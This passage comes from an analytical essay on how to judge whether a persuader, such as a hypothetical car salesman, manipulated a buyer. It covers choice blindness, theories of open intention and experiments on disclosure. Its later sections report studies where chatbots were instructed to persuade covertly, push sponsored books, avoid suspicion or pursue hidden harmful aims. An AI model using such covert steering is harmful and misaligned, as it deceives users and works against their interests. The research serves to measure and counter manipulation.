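| Undecided, then supported a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

Hall and colleagues add these up to 48% (the rounded figures give 47%) who were open to changing sides, and contrast this with the 10% or so that pollsters had counted as undecided. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it was, because the 48% includes the roughly 18% of the group who were undecided at the start, two-thirds of whom did not move. The share who gave up a stated intention was 29%, which is still a lot for a few minutes with a doctored form.

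A test in Argentina did not reproduce this part of the result. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used trained magicians to run a version with 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants detected 40% of the altered answers that they had to justify, and 48 of the 56 missed at least one. Yet nobody who had named a candidate changed their voting intention. In an online version that 3,106 people finished, participants missed 55% of the altered answers, and 5% of the treated group changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The Argentines named a candidate, which could hide a slight weakening of support that would show up on the line the Swedes marked, but a full switch would have shown up in both countries.

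Some of the Argentines said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or the questions had not touched on what they really believed. Around half of the Swedes whose voting intentions did not change mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Their intentions evidently did not depend on their opinions about petrol tax. An experimenter can therefore change someone's stated attitudes unnoticed without changing how they intend to vote.

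The experimenters explained the trick straight afterwards, to some participants' relief, so it is also unknown how long the Swedish shift would have lasted. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study in the United States, found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) describe increased preferences for swapped options seconds after the choice. These findings don't show whether a changed plan would last for weeks.

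### Noticing and saying nothing

Recent work casts doubt on whether people miss these changes. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs on a screen, and swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. Ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most of the ten made up reasons for liking the wrong picture, which looks just like choice blindness to an observer even though these people knew what had happened.

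When 23 other participants saw the black-and-white faces from the original study, they later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported, and over a third of all the pictures they picked out were wrong. So some people do seem to lose track, especially when the options look alike. In both experiments, though, participants' pupils widened more after unreported swaps than after unaltered choices, which suggests surprise. Rieznik and colleagues found a comparable sign in Argentina, where people felt less confident about altered answers even when they let them stand. Rieznik's team calls this unconscious detection, while Grassi and colleagues think many such people are aware of the swap and keep quiet. A simpler possibility in the Argentine case is that the alterations turned strong answers into mild ones, and people may feel less sure of a mild answer.

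Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with paper forms and conjuring tricks. Someone who sees an unexpected answer in what looks like their own handwriting has good reason to blame themselves. The Swedish voters who corrected an answer thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and only one person suspected the experimenter. The study of these voters is therefore stronger evidence that people miss the experimenter's influence than that they miss the changed answer.

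In other studies, how often people notice changes varies widely. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that about 10% of adolescents mentioned a swap at the time and over half did so afterwards, whether or not the choice was relevant to them. Grassi and colleagues cite work in which children spotted about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct. Forgetting does not seem to fully explain why people miss changes, as the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates. The 88 people in that study detected 40.5% of alterations.

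Choice blindness is also a poor test of whether changes go unnoticed because they are small. The alterations to the Swedish forms were large, and people were no better at catching the largest ones than the smallest. People missed them because they trusted a record of their own answers. A persuader can use that trust without any sleight of hand. If the salesman had said "you were looking at around £11,000, weren't you?", he would have been giving Ana a false account of her own answer, as the altered forms did.

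### What to look for in a real case

A record of the steps shows how far someone's plans moved, but judging whether they moved *because* the steps were small requires different evidence.

The best evidence that Ana missed the change would be something she said before any dispute arose, such as a text to a friend from the showroom saying "found one, about what I planned to spend". The evidence would be even stronger if she was shocked when the friend reminded her of the £8,000. Her silence in front of the salesman is much weaker evidence, because people who notice a change often say nothing. A fluent explanation of why she needed an estate car does not show that this was her reason for buying one, since people can argue well for answers they never gave.

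The judge should also check for the conditions under which low-balling works. Did the buyer first agree freely, aloud, and to the same person who then raised the price? Was each rise well under half of the previous total? Did the salesman ever restate her position, in speech or on an order form, in a way that left out or changed her limit?

Several findings would count against the small-step account. If Ana said halfway through that she was now thousands over her budget, she had noticed the change, so something else must explain her decision, perhaps pressure or a real change of mind. If she went home, compared the total with her savings, and signed with a different salesman the next day, politeness or feeling indebted to the first salesman would explain little. And if she would have refused the car without the false claim about the lender, that lie explains why she agreed, however small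 the step it came with.

The most direct test is to show similar customers the full price at the start. If as many of them buy the £19,091 car, the steps made no difference. Even if the steps do make a difference overall, they may not have changed a particular buyer's decision. In the low-ball studies, about 33 in 100 people accepted the higher cost when they heard it first, and about 54 in 100 did when they heard it late. Assuming that hearing it late put off nobody who would otherwise have agreed, roughly six in ten of those who accepted the late increase would have said yes anyway. Ana's total rose by far more than the increases that worked in those studies, so the chance that she would have bought the car anyway could be quite different. Someone who knows only that the price rose in stages and that she paid it does not yet know whether the stages were the reason.

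## Establishing how open the persuader's aim was

What Ana could notice depended partly on what the salesman let her see. A persuader can be open about one thing and secretive about another, though people often describe him as simply one or the other. He can also hide something only slightly, by leaving it where the other person could find it if they looked.

### What a persuader can hide

There are four things he might keep from her:

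1. That anyone is influencing her. The Swedish voters with the doctored survey forms did not know this.
2. What he is trying to bring about. A neighbour who praises a school may want company on the morning drive.
3. How he is doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The patient may know which choice the surgeon favours and still not realise that the wording matters.
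4. How far the influence has gone or will go. The man who gave to charity did not know that a talk about good causes would end with a monthly payment.

Writers who connect manipulation with secrecy differ on which item on this list they mean. The encyclopedia quotes several of them. Alan Ware says the listener does not know or understand how the influence works. Radim Belohrad says the manipulator always presents a false aim. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the methods obscure the aim and let the manipulator deny it.

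The four versions of Ana's purchase come out differently:

| Version | That he is influencing her | His aim | His method | How far he will go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) True statements, known commission | open | open | open | not stated |
| (b) True statements, hidden commission | open, but it looks like neutral advice | hidden | partly hidden | not stated |
| (c) One false claim | open | open | hidden at the warranty step | not stated |
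| (d) Nagging and guilt | open | open | open | not stated |

The last column is the same for every version because he never warned her that there would be five recommendations, so even (a) is less open than it first appears. The method in (b) is partly hidden because she heard his recommendations without knowing that his commission might affect what he chose to mention.

### Aims that the speaker wants recognised

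Philosophers of language have worked out in some detail what makes an aim open. Grice (1957), who calls the speaker's aim an "intention", asks in *Meaning* how telling somebody something differs from merely getting them to think it. His answer has three conditions, and he shows by example why each is needed.

1. The speaker aims to produce a belief in the listener. This is not enough, because someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene aims to make the detective suspect him, but tells the detective nothing.
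2. The speaker also wants the listener to recognise that aim. This is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, she can see that he wants her to believe John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he wanted.
3. The speaker wants this recognition to help produce the belief. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make her husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought that the person who drew it was trying to inform him.

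Grice adds that recognising the aim must give the listener a reason to respond, not just cause a reaction. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a request to blush, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything. The response must be the sort of thing the listener can control. Open communication in this sense leaves the listener free to refuse, as rational persuasion does.

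But Grice's conditions apply to what the speaker is telling someone, not to any further purpose. If a speaker gives a man information to get him to do something, that action is not part of what the speaker meant. The salesman in (b) is completely open, in Grice's sense, when he tells Ana that a model has automatic braking. He wants her to believe it on his word, and he hides only why he brought it up. So a judge who finds that every statement was open has not yet shown that the speaker's aim was open too.

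### Recognised, but not meant to be

Grice's three conditions allow a kind of secrecy. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, showed this with a case of staged evidence. A showroom version would go roughly like this. A salesman wants Ana to believe that a car has had a careful owner, so he puts a folder of service receipts on the passenger seat. He knows she is watching him through a window, but she thinks he hasn't seen her. She doesn't trust the folder, because she saw him put it there. But she concludes that he wants her to think the car was well looked after, and she believes it was, because she assumes he wouldn't want her to think so unless it were true.

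All three conditions hold. He aims to make her believe something, he wants her to recognise that aim, and she believes it because she recognises that aim. But he has not told her anything. She thinks she has found out something he did not mean her to find out, and he is relying on that mistake. Strawson therefore added a fourth condition, that the speaker wants the listener to recognise that he wants his aim recognised.

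A persuader's aim is not open just because the other person recognizes it. If Ana works out the aim that the salesman is hiding, she is better protected, but he has not been open with her. He can also be open without her noticing, for example if he puts up a large notice about his commission and she walks past without reading it.

Strawson saw that a more elaborate deception might satisfy all four conditions, which would make a fifth necessary, and so on. He called this "logically embarrassing". Grice eventually stopped adding conditions and required only that the speaker have no "sneaky intention". According to *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, the extra conditions were never needed, because Grice's first idea was of a single aim that includes its own recognition. Bach and Harnish build their theory on such aims in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*. Grice's ban on sneaky aims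 is probably the most useful version for a judge, who can look for anything the persuader needed the listener not to know.

### How obvious the aim has to be

Another way to avoid an endless "he knows that she knows that he knows" is to ask what people can work out instead of what they know, as Sperber and Wilson (1996) do in *Relevance*. Something is *manifest* to a person if they could perceive or infer it. It is *mutually manifest* to two people if it is manifest to both and each could also perceive or infer that it is manifest to both. In the staged-evidence case, the salesman's aim is manifest to Ana and to him, but it is not mutually manifest, because she cannot tell that he knows she is watching.

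A fact can be more or less manifest to a person, and Sperber and Wilson say that no clear line separates a very weakly manifest fact from one the person could not work out at all. Ana's salesman might mention his commission on page four of the finance terms, wear a badge that reads "commission sales", or tell her directly that he earns more if she spends more. Ana could in principle learn about the commission in all three cases, but it is barely manifest if it appears only in the finance terms, and only when he tells her are both certain that the other knows.

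Pointing something out can matter even when it is already in plain view. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, a woman on holiday sets out for a walk in summer clothes, and an old man on a bench looks pointedly up at the sky. She could have seen the few small clouds without his help, but she would have thought nothing of them. His look gives her a reason to expect rain. By the same reasoning, "it was in the paperwork" is a weak defence for a salesman who pointed out only the parts that helped him.

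An aim can also be manifest without being real. In *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, Recanati (1986) points out that people can infer things that are false. If the salesman in (b) has a desk marked "customer advice" and begins by asking what Ana needs, she can reasonably infer that he is there to advise her, even though that is not his aim. Recanati's own argument is that Grice's conditions are too strict, because a person can assert something without aiming to be believed. That objection matters less here, because a persuader normally wants to be believed.

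### Aims that fail once the listener sees them

Some aims are easier to achieve when people recognise them. If a skater sees that a stranger is trying to warn her about thin ice, that helps to put her on her guard. For other aims, recognition makes no difference. Someone who says "I'm sleepy" while yawning will be believed because of the yawn. Recognition spoils a third kind of aim, as when a person runs himself down to seem modest. Strawson's example is showing off, which is likely to disgust people who see its purpose. Experimenters can find out which kind an aim is by announcing it and measuring what changes.

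The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas included this kind of concealment in his theory of social action. He distinguished people who talk to reach an agreement from people who act *strategically*, pursuing their goals whether or not others consent. Strategic action can be open, as with bullying or rewards, or concealed behind a pretence of seeking agreement, according to a summary of the theory by ATLAS.ti, a maker of research software. Concealed strategic action works only while the other person believes the pretence. The salesman acts strategically in the open in (d), but in (b) he depends on Ana's taking him for an adviser.

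Habermas also distinguishes deliberate deception, which he calls manipulation, from deception the speaker is unaware of, which he calls distorted communication. A salesman might sincerely think he recommends whatever suits the customer, and not notice that he nearly always recommends the more expensive car. He then conceals his commission's influence from Ana without knowing it. Someone who looked only for a conscious plan to deceive would miss this.

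Habermas's theory relies on a distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning, and what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as alarm. *Emancipation and Rhetoric* reports that philosophers still dispute whether this distinction exists, and discusses Erling Skjei's and Allen Wood's criticisms of Habermas's version. In any case, a further effect isn't always a sign of concealment, since a friend who tells jokes to cheer someone up may be happy to admit it.

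### Speech that only looks cooperative

D'Ambrosio (2026), in *A theory of manipulative speech*, draws on similar ideas to describe manipulative speech as "covertly strategic speech". He finds two norms in Grice's work on conversation: speakers should work with their audience (*Cooperativity*) and be open about what they are doing (*Publicity*). A manipulative speaker breaks the first norm by furthering her own goals at the audience's expense. She breaks the second by intending her speech to look cooperative and taking steps to ensure that it does.

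The account handles (b) well, provided that the recommendations worked against Ana's goals. If the salesman had been on a flat wage and had suggested the same car because she wanted it, he would have hidden his pay without breaking Cooperativity. Anyone applying the account therefore has to know what Ana wanted before she met him. The lie about the lender in (c) also fits the account, but only for the warranty. In (a) she knows what he gains, so he is covertly strategic only if he disguises something else.

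Open nagging does not fit D'Ambrosio's account of manipulative speech. The salesman in (d) may be working against Ana's goals, but he doesn't try to hide it. Yet people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation. So on this account, either (d) is not manipulative speech or the salesman is hiding something after all, and whether all manipulation is hidden depends on the definition. Which is true of (d) depends on whether he really gave up his lunch break for Ana. If he did, he is pressuring her openly. If he never takes lunch before three, he has invented a debt and presented it as real, which is covertly strategic.

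Hints are harder to classify. Strawson says that someone who insinuates wants the listener to suspect the aim, "but not more than suspect" it, so the speaker can deny it. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, show why this is useful with the example of a driver who wants to bribe a policeman but does not know whether he is honest. A corrupt policeman can accept a veiled offer, and an honest one can ignore it. The driver is being strategic and hiding something, but if the policeman is corrupt, they both want the same thing, so the hint does not work at the policeman's expense. On D'Ambrosio's account, then, being deniable is not enough to make a hint manipulative.

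*Strategic conversation* discusses a hint that comes closer. Justin, who is jealous, asks Janet whether she has been seeing her old boyfriend Valentino this past week. She replies, truthfully, that Valentino has mononucleosis. This suggests that she hasn't seen him, but she can deny having said so. If she has seen him, her reply is what D'Ambrosio describes, one that looks like a helpful answer but is meant to stop Justin from pressing her. If she hasn't, it is only an indirect "no". Because her words are the same in both cases, nobody could tell from a transcript which one it was.

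A speaker can even leave the meaning undecided until the listener reacts. *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) calls this "pied piping". For example, Ana's salesman might remark that most of his customers end up going a bit bigger. He can say he meant the boot if she objects to the price, and show her the estate car if she doesn't.

Pinker (2008) argues that an indirect request differs in kind from a direct one, even when both people can infer each other's aims with high confidence, because only direct words create common knowledge. Ana may be sure that the persuader was talking about money and still feel unable to answer as though he had said so. But some hints are merely tactful. *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability* lists politeness, deniability and strategy among the usual reasons for insinuating.

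### Three good reviews out of ten

Openness also affects what a listener can sensibly conclude from true information. For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and ten buyers have reviewed it. Each review has a 0.7 chance of being positive if the product is good and a 0.4 chance if it is bad. The seller shows a customer three of the reviews, all genuine and positive.

A customer who thinks that the seller drew the three at random compares how likely three positives are in each case:

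- good product: 0.7³ = 0.343
- bad product: 0.4³ = 0.064

As the two possibilities started out equally likely, the chance that the product is good is 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.064) = 0.84.

Another customer knows that the seller shows three positive reviews whenever he has three to show. When she sees three, she learns only that at least three of the ten were positive. She calculates how likely that was by adding the chances of zero, one and two positive reviews and subtracting the total from 1.

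| Positive reviews out of ten | If the product is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3¹⁰ = 0.00001 | 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006 |
| One | 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ = 0.00014 | 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ = 0.040 |
| Two | 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ = 0.00145 | 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸ = 0.121 |
| At least three | 0.998 | 0.833 |

Her answer is 0.998 ÷ (0.998 + 0.833) = 0.545, or about 55%. She has learned almost nothing, because the seller would have got his three reviews five times out of six even if the product were bad.

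Most real customers don't know how the seller chose, but they have suspicions. If a customer thinks he was equally likely to pick the good ones or draw at random, whatever the product's quality, she averages the two sets of figures and gets 60%, which is much closer to 55% than to 84%. Three positives in a row would be fairly unusual in a random draw, so seeing them should make her more suspicious of the seller as well as more hopeful about the product.

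| What the customer believes about the seller | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|
| He drew three reviews at random | 84% |
| There is one chance in ten that he picked positive ones | 74% |
| There is an even chance that he picked positive ones | 60% |
| He certainly picked three positive ones | 55% |
| He showed every positive review he had | 4% |

In the last row the other seven reviews must all be negative, which would be very surprising for a good product.

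To get from 84% to 55%, a customer needs to know that the seller picked the reviews he showed her and how many he picked from. Knowing that he wants to sell, as any customer does, is not enough. Ana knew about the salesman's commission in (a), but she could still have made the 84% mistake if he had shown her three happy owners. Knowing about the commission would only have given her a reason to ask how he had chosen them.

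The seller might reply that he told the customer nothing and only showed her some reviews. Grice's photograph example offers him some support, but Sperber and Wilson have since argued that a theory of communication must cover showing as well as telling. An honest seller would do better to show her all the reviews, and he loses nothing by including the bad ones. A good product typically has seven positive reviews out of ten, and a customer who sees seven positive and three negative reviews can be 86% confident that the product is good.

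The figures are invented, and few shoppers could do the calculation. It also assumes that the reviews are independent, though real ones may not be. But whatever the exact numbers, a customer who mistakes hand-picked reviews for a random sample will think better of the product than she should.

### Questions that show how open the aim was

A judge cannot observe an aim directly, so it helps to start with who pays the persuader, and for what. If the salesman earns commission on the total, he gains from each of Ana's five steps. If he earns a bonus only on warranties, that might explain the lie about the lender but not the estate car. The judge should also find out when Ana learned how the salesman is paid, and whether he told her or left her to find out. Pay is only evidence of an aim, because many people on commission give good advice, and an unpaid friend may badly want her to buy his cousin's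 car.

The salesman may also have left out something important. There may have been a cheaper car with automatic braking on the same forecourt, or he may have known that most buyers who took the five-year loan regretted it. No one can mention everything, so an omission matters only if it bore on Ana's decision and he had reason to know that it did. How he treated other customers can help show whether an omission was deliberate. If he mentioned the cheaper car only to people who were about to walk out, he had not simply forgotten to tell Ana about it.

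The last question is whether the salesman would have denied his aim if Ana had asked. Strawson says open aims have "essential avowability", meaning that the speaker can admit them without defeating the purpose. If Ana asked, "Are you trying to get me to spend more than £8,000?", the salesman in (a) or (d) could say yes and carry on. In (b) he would have to lie or stop passing for a neutral adviser. In (c) he could readily admit the aim, so Ana would also need to ask about the method, for instance whether the lender would put the warranty requirement in writing.

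A guess about what the salesman would have said is weaker evidence than what he did say, and even a real denial may be innocent. A job candidate would probably not admit to wearing a suit to impress, and a salesman who has never noticed his own bias will deny it in good faith. His sales training, his messages to colleagues and his explanation of the deal to his manager are better evidence of his aim. If Ana asked how he was paid and he said he was on a flat wage, the judge can use that answer instead of guessing what he would have said.

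## Telling listeners the aim and measuring the difference

A judge can only guess what Ana would have done if the salesman in version (b) had told her about his commission. Experimenters can measure the effect of revealing a persuader's aim by sending the same persuader to two groups, telling only one group the aim, and comparing how much the persuader sways each group.

Psychologists ran such tests long before chatbots existed. In a *forewarning* experiment, some participants learn in advance that a speaker wants to change their minds. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined these experiments in two meta-analyses in 2003. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites them for the principle that people resist more when they recognise a persuasive aim. A later meta-analysis, by John Banas and Stephen Rains, also covered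 *inoculation*, in which people first hear a weakened version of an argument together with its rebuttal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports that this meta-analysis found an average gain in resistance of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's *persuasion knowledge model* (1994) explains why a warning might work. People learn from experience how others try to persuade them. Once they recognise an attempt, they can treat the message as coming from someone who wants something rather than as neutral advice. If that is right, a disclosure should matter only when listeners learn something from it that they had not already worked out. For example, telling a customer that a car salesman wants to sell cars should change very little.

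### A chatbot that argues for a policy

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this idea on 1,500 adults in the UK. Each person rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign. They told it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to admit that it was trying to persuade. Everyone used the same chatbot, and its server received no information about what each participant had seen.

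One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with an official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, much as EU law now requires. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with added text saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to tell them so. The card also stated which position the chatbot would argue for and how, and quoted the instructions.

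Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group without a disclosure, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw the aim and instructions.

The AI label failed even though almost 98% of the people who saw it could recall it afterwards. They learned nothing new from it, because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered a label that was not there. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had already reported the same result for written messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Most of those participants believed the labels, as Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, but the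 messages still moved their views by almost 10 points.

People who saw the aim and instructions argued back more in their heads, felt cooler towards the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not become noticeably angrier or cut the conversation short, and if anything they wrote slightly more messages. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. A campaign that admits its aim therefore loses goodwill as well as the argument, which gives it a reason not to disclose it.

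Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the longer card made the difference. The card disclosed both the aim to persuade and the orders to hide it, and the orders may have put people off more than the aim did. Ana's equivalent would be learning both that the salesman earns commission and that his manager told him not to mention it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose their 60 policies from those on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, so the figures do not describe policies in general.

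The remaining 6.3 points may not all reflect the merits of the arguments. In the example of the three hand-picked reviews, knowing how the seller had picked them should have removed nearly 90% of the customer's gain in confidence, not half. The right reduction for the chatbot's facts might be larger or smaller than for the reviews, depending on what the chatbot left out, and the experiment did not measure that.

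### A chatbot that sells books

Disclosure had a much smaller effect in an experiment on shopping. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

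Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page, with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Pushy chatbot:** a chatbot with instructions to steer people strongly towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled chatbot:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with an advance warning that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
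- **Subtle chatbot:** a chatbot with instructions to steer people without making them suspicious.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
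|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Pushy chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference, so the effect came from the instruction to persuade, which had similar results in all five language models the researchers tried.

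The 5.7-percentage-point gap between the pushy and the labelled chatbot could be due to chance, but that does not show that the warning and labels were useless. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The pushy chatbot's figure was 34.4 points above the neutral chatbot's, so a 15-point fall would have removed 44% of its effect. The labels could therefore have had no effect, or one nearly as large as that of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card. Timing also weakens the comparison a little, because the researchers tested the pushy chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled and subtle ones in February.

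Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points for each of the three persuading chatbots, by 3.2 for the neutral one, and by 1.2 for the search page, where the fall could be chance.

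Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. That conclusion seems too strong. In every version, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. The figures also include people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to reconsider. Even so, about one in six of the people who first kept a book after talking to the pushy chatbot (26 of roughly 152) swapped it for cash after learning the truth.

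### What a persuader gives up to avoid suspicion

Both the pushy and the subtle chatbot hid their aim. The pushy one had no limit on its enthusiasm, while the subtle one had to avoid detection, which made it about 20 points less effective. After checking the method against human coders, Salvi and colleagues used language models to code every book description for eleven persuasive techniques. They compared how each chatbot treated sponsored and other books.

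| Difference in treatment | Pushy chatbot | Subtle chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes more often | 65 points | 33 points |
| Added warnings or caveats to other books more often | 55 points | 38 points |
| Gave other books flat, brief descriptions more often | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words about a sponsored book | 67 words | 29 words |

These differences, together with some other features of the language, statistically account for more than 90% of the gap in sponsored choices. This is a correlation, because the chatbots picked their techniques during each conversation, and some readers may have been both easier to persuade and more likely to prompt a personal recommendation. But the general pattern makes sense, since a persuader who wants to go unnoticed has to leave out the most one-sided remarks, and much of the persuasion comes from those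 remarks.

The subtle chatbot's advantage is less clear. For every 100 people, the pushy chatbot produced about 34 more sponsored choices than the neutral one, and about 12 more people noticed bias. The subtle chatbot produced about 14 more sponsored choices than the neutral one, and about 4 more people noticed bias. With either chatbot, roughly one extra person noticed for every three extra sales. The increase of 4 could be due to chance, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that subtlety reduced extra sales and detection by about the same proportion. Subtlety would therefore mainly benefit a seller who has a lot to lose from being caught.

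The chatbots' caveats and flat descriptions of the *other* books were the techniques most closely associated with a sponsored choice. Ana's judge should therefore ask what the salesman said about the cars he did not recommend. If he spent ten minutes on the estate and dismissed the hatchback as "fine for short trips", every word may have been true, and what he said about the estate would not reveal the problem.

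### Why the results differ

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the chatbot's actual instructions, while Salvi and colleagues' participants got a warning and a one-word label. Orchinik and Rand's experiments suggest that the amount of detail doesn't explain the different results. Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a four-sentence explanation that chatbots can have motives other than giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade, and may select information to favour one side.

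This short lesson reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the two experiments, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, a few general sentences had about the same proportional effect as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card.

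The 48% reduction averaged only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the chatbots had less effect to begin with. The chatbots also nearly always argued against a person's starting position. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, so part of the measured change would have happened without any persuasion. The lesson could not prevent that part, so it may have removed more than 48% of the persuasion itself.

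The AI label failed because it told people nothing new, but that does not explain the result in the shop. Fewer than a quarter of the pushy chatbot's customers noticed any bias, so a "Sponsored" label should have told most people something new. Many may have overlooked the label, but the survey asked about "bias", and someone who had seen an openly labelled advertisement might reasonably answer that they had noticed none. The detection score of 35.1% is therefore a poor measure of how many people read the labels.

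Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't consider this when judging what the chatbot told them. The warnings that worked were about the arguments. Orchinik and Rand's lesson taught people to expect selective information, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card showed them the order to persuade. A shopper who knows only that one book is sponsored may still believe the chatbot when it calls a rival book slow. The labelled chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The label resembles a "commission sales" badge in a showroom, which doesn't warn buyers that the salesman will say a lot about the dearer car and very little about the cheaper one.

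Whether we measure opinions or choices may also matter. An opinion scale records any weakening of the persuader's influence, but a choice may stay the same. Suppose a reader would prefer another book to the sponsored one by 4 points out of 100, and the chatbot adds 12 points to the sponsored book's appeal. The reader now prefers the sponsored book by 8 points. If a disclosure halves the chatbot's contribution to 6 points, the reader still prefers the sponsored book by 2 points and chooses it.

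The book experiment matches Ana's case more closely in one respect, because she also had to make a choice. But a reader who takes the wrong free book loses very little, while Ana had £11,000 at stake and more reason to act on a warning. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to expensive purchases.

The explanation based on what the disclosure described fits the three studies best, but it is uncertain because the studies also differ in subject and measures. Researchers could test it directly by showing book buyers the chatbot's instructions, including the order to make sponsored books sound "significantly more attractive". If sponsored choices then fell by half, the short label was probably the problem, but if they hardly changed, the difference probably comes from shopping itself.

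### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

A disclosure can also describe the persuader's methods as they appear. Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that does this, and tested it on 488 Americans who chose a topic from a short list and asked a chatbot for advice on it. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

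About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might work on the reader, and the hidden objective it might serve.

People in the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The difference is 0.50 standard deviations, somewhat more than the average effect in the older research on forewarning and inoculation. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and rated its advice as more biased.

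An earlier trial with 12 people helps explain why naming a tactic might be useful. One participant felt that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Others ignored the explanations when they could already see the manipulation, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. The researchers therefore made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

People who recognised the manipulation did not always resist it openly. DISARM users simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages, disputed what the chatbot said in 28%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Their intention to follow the advice also fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did. This is another reason not to read much into Ana's silence in the showroom.

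The DISARM interface read notes that no real customer sees, in which the chatbot recorded its tactic and hidden objective before each reply. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement scores were only 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance. Since trained researchers disagreed this much, anyone judging a transcript should be slow to name a tactic without other evidence of the speaker's aim.

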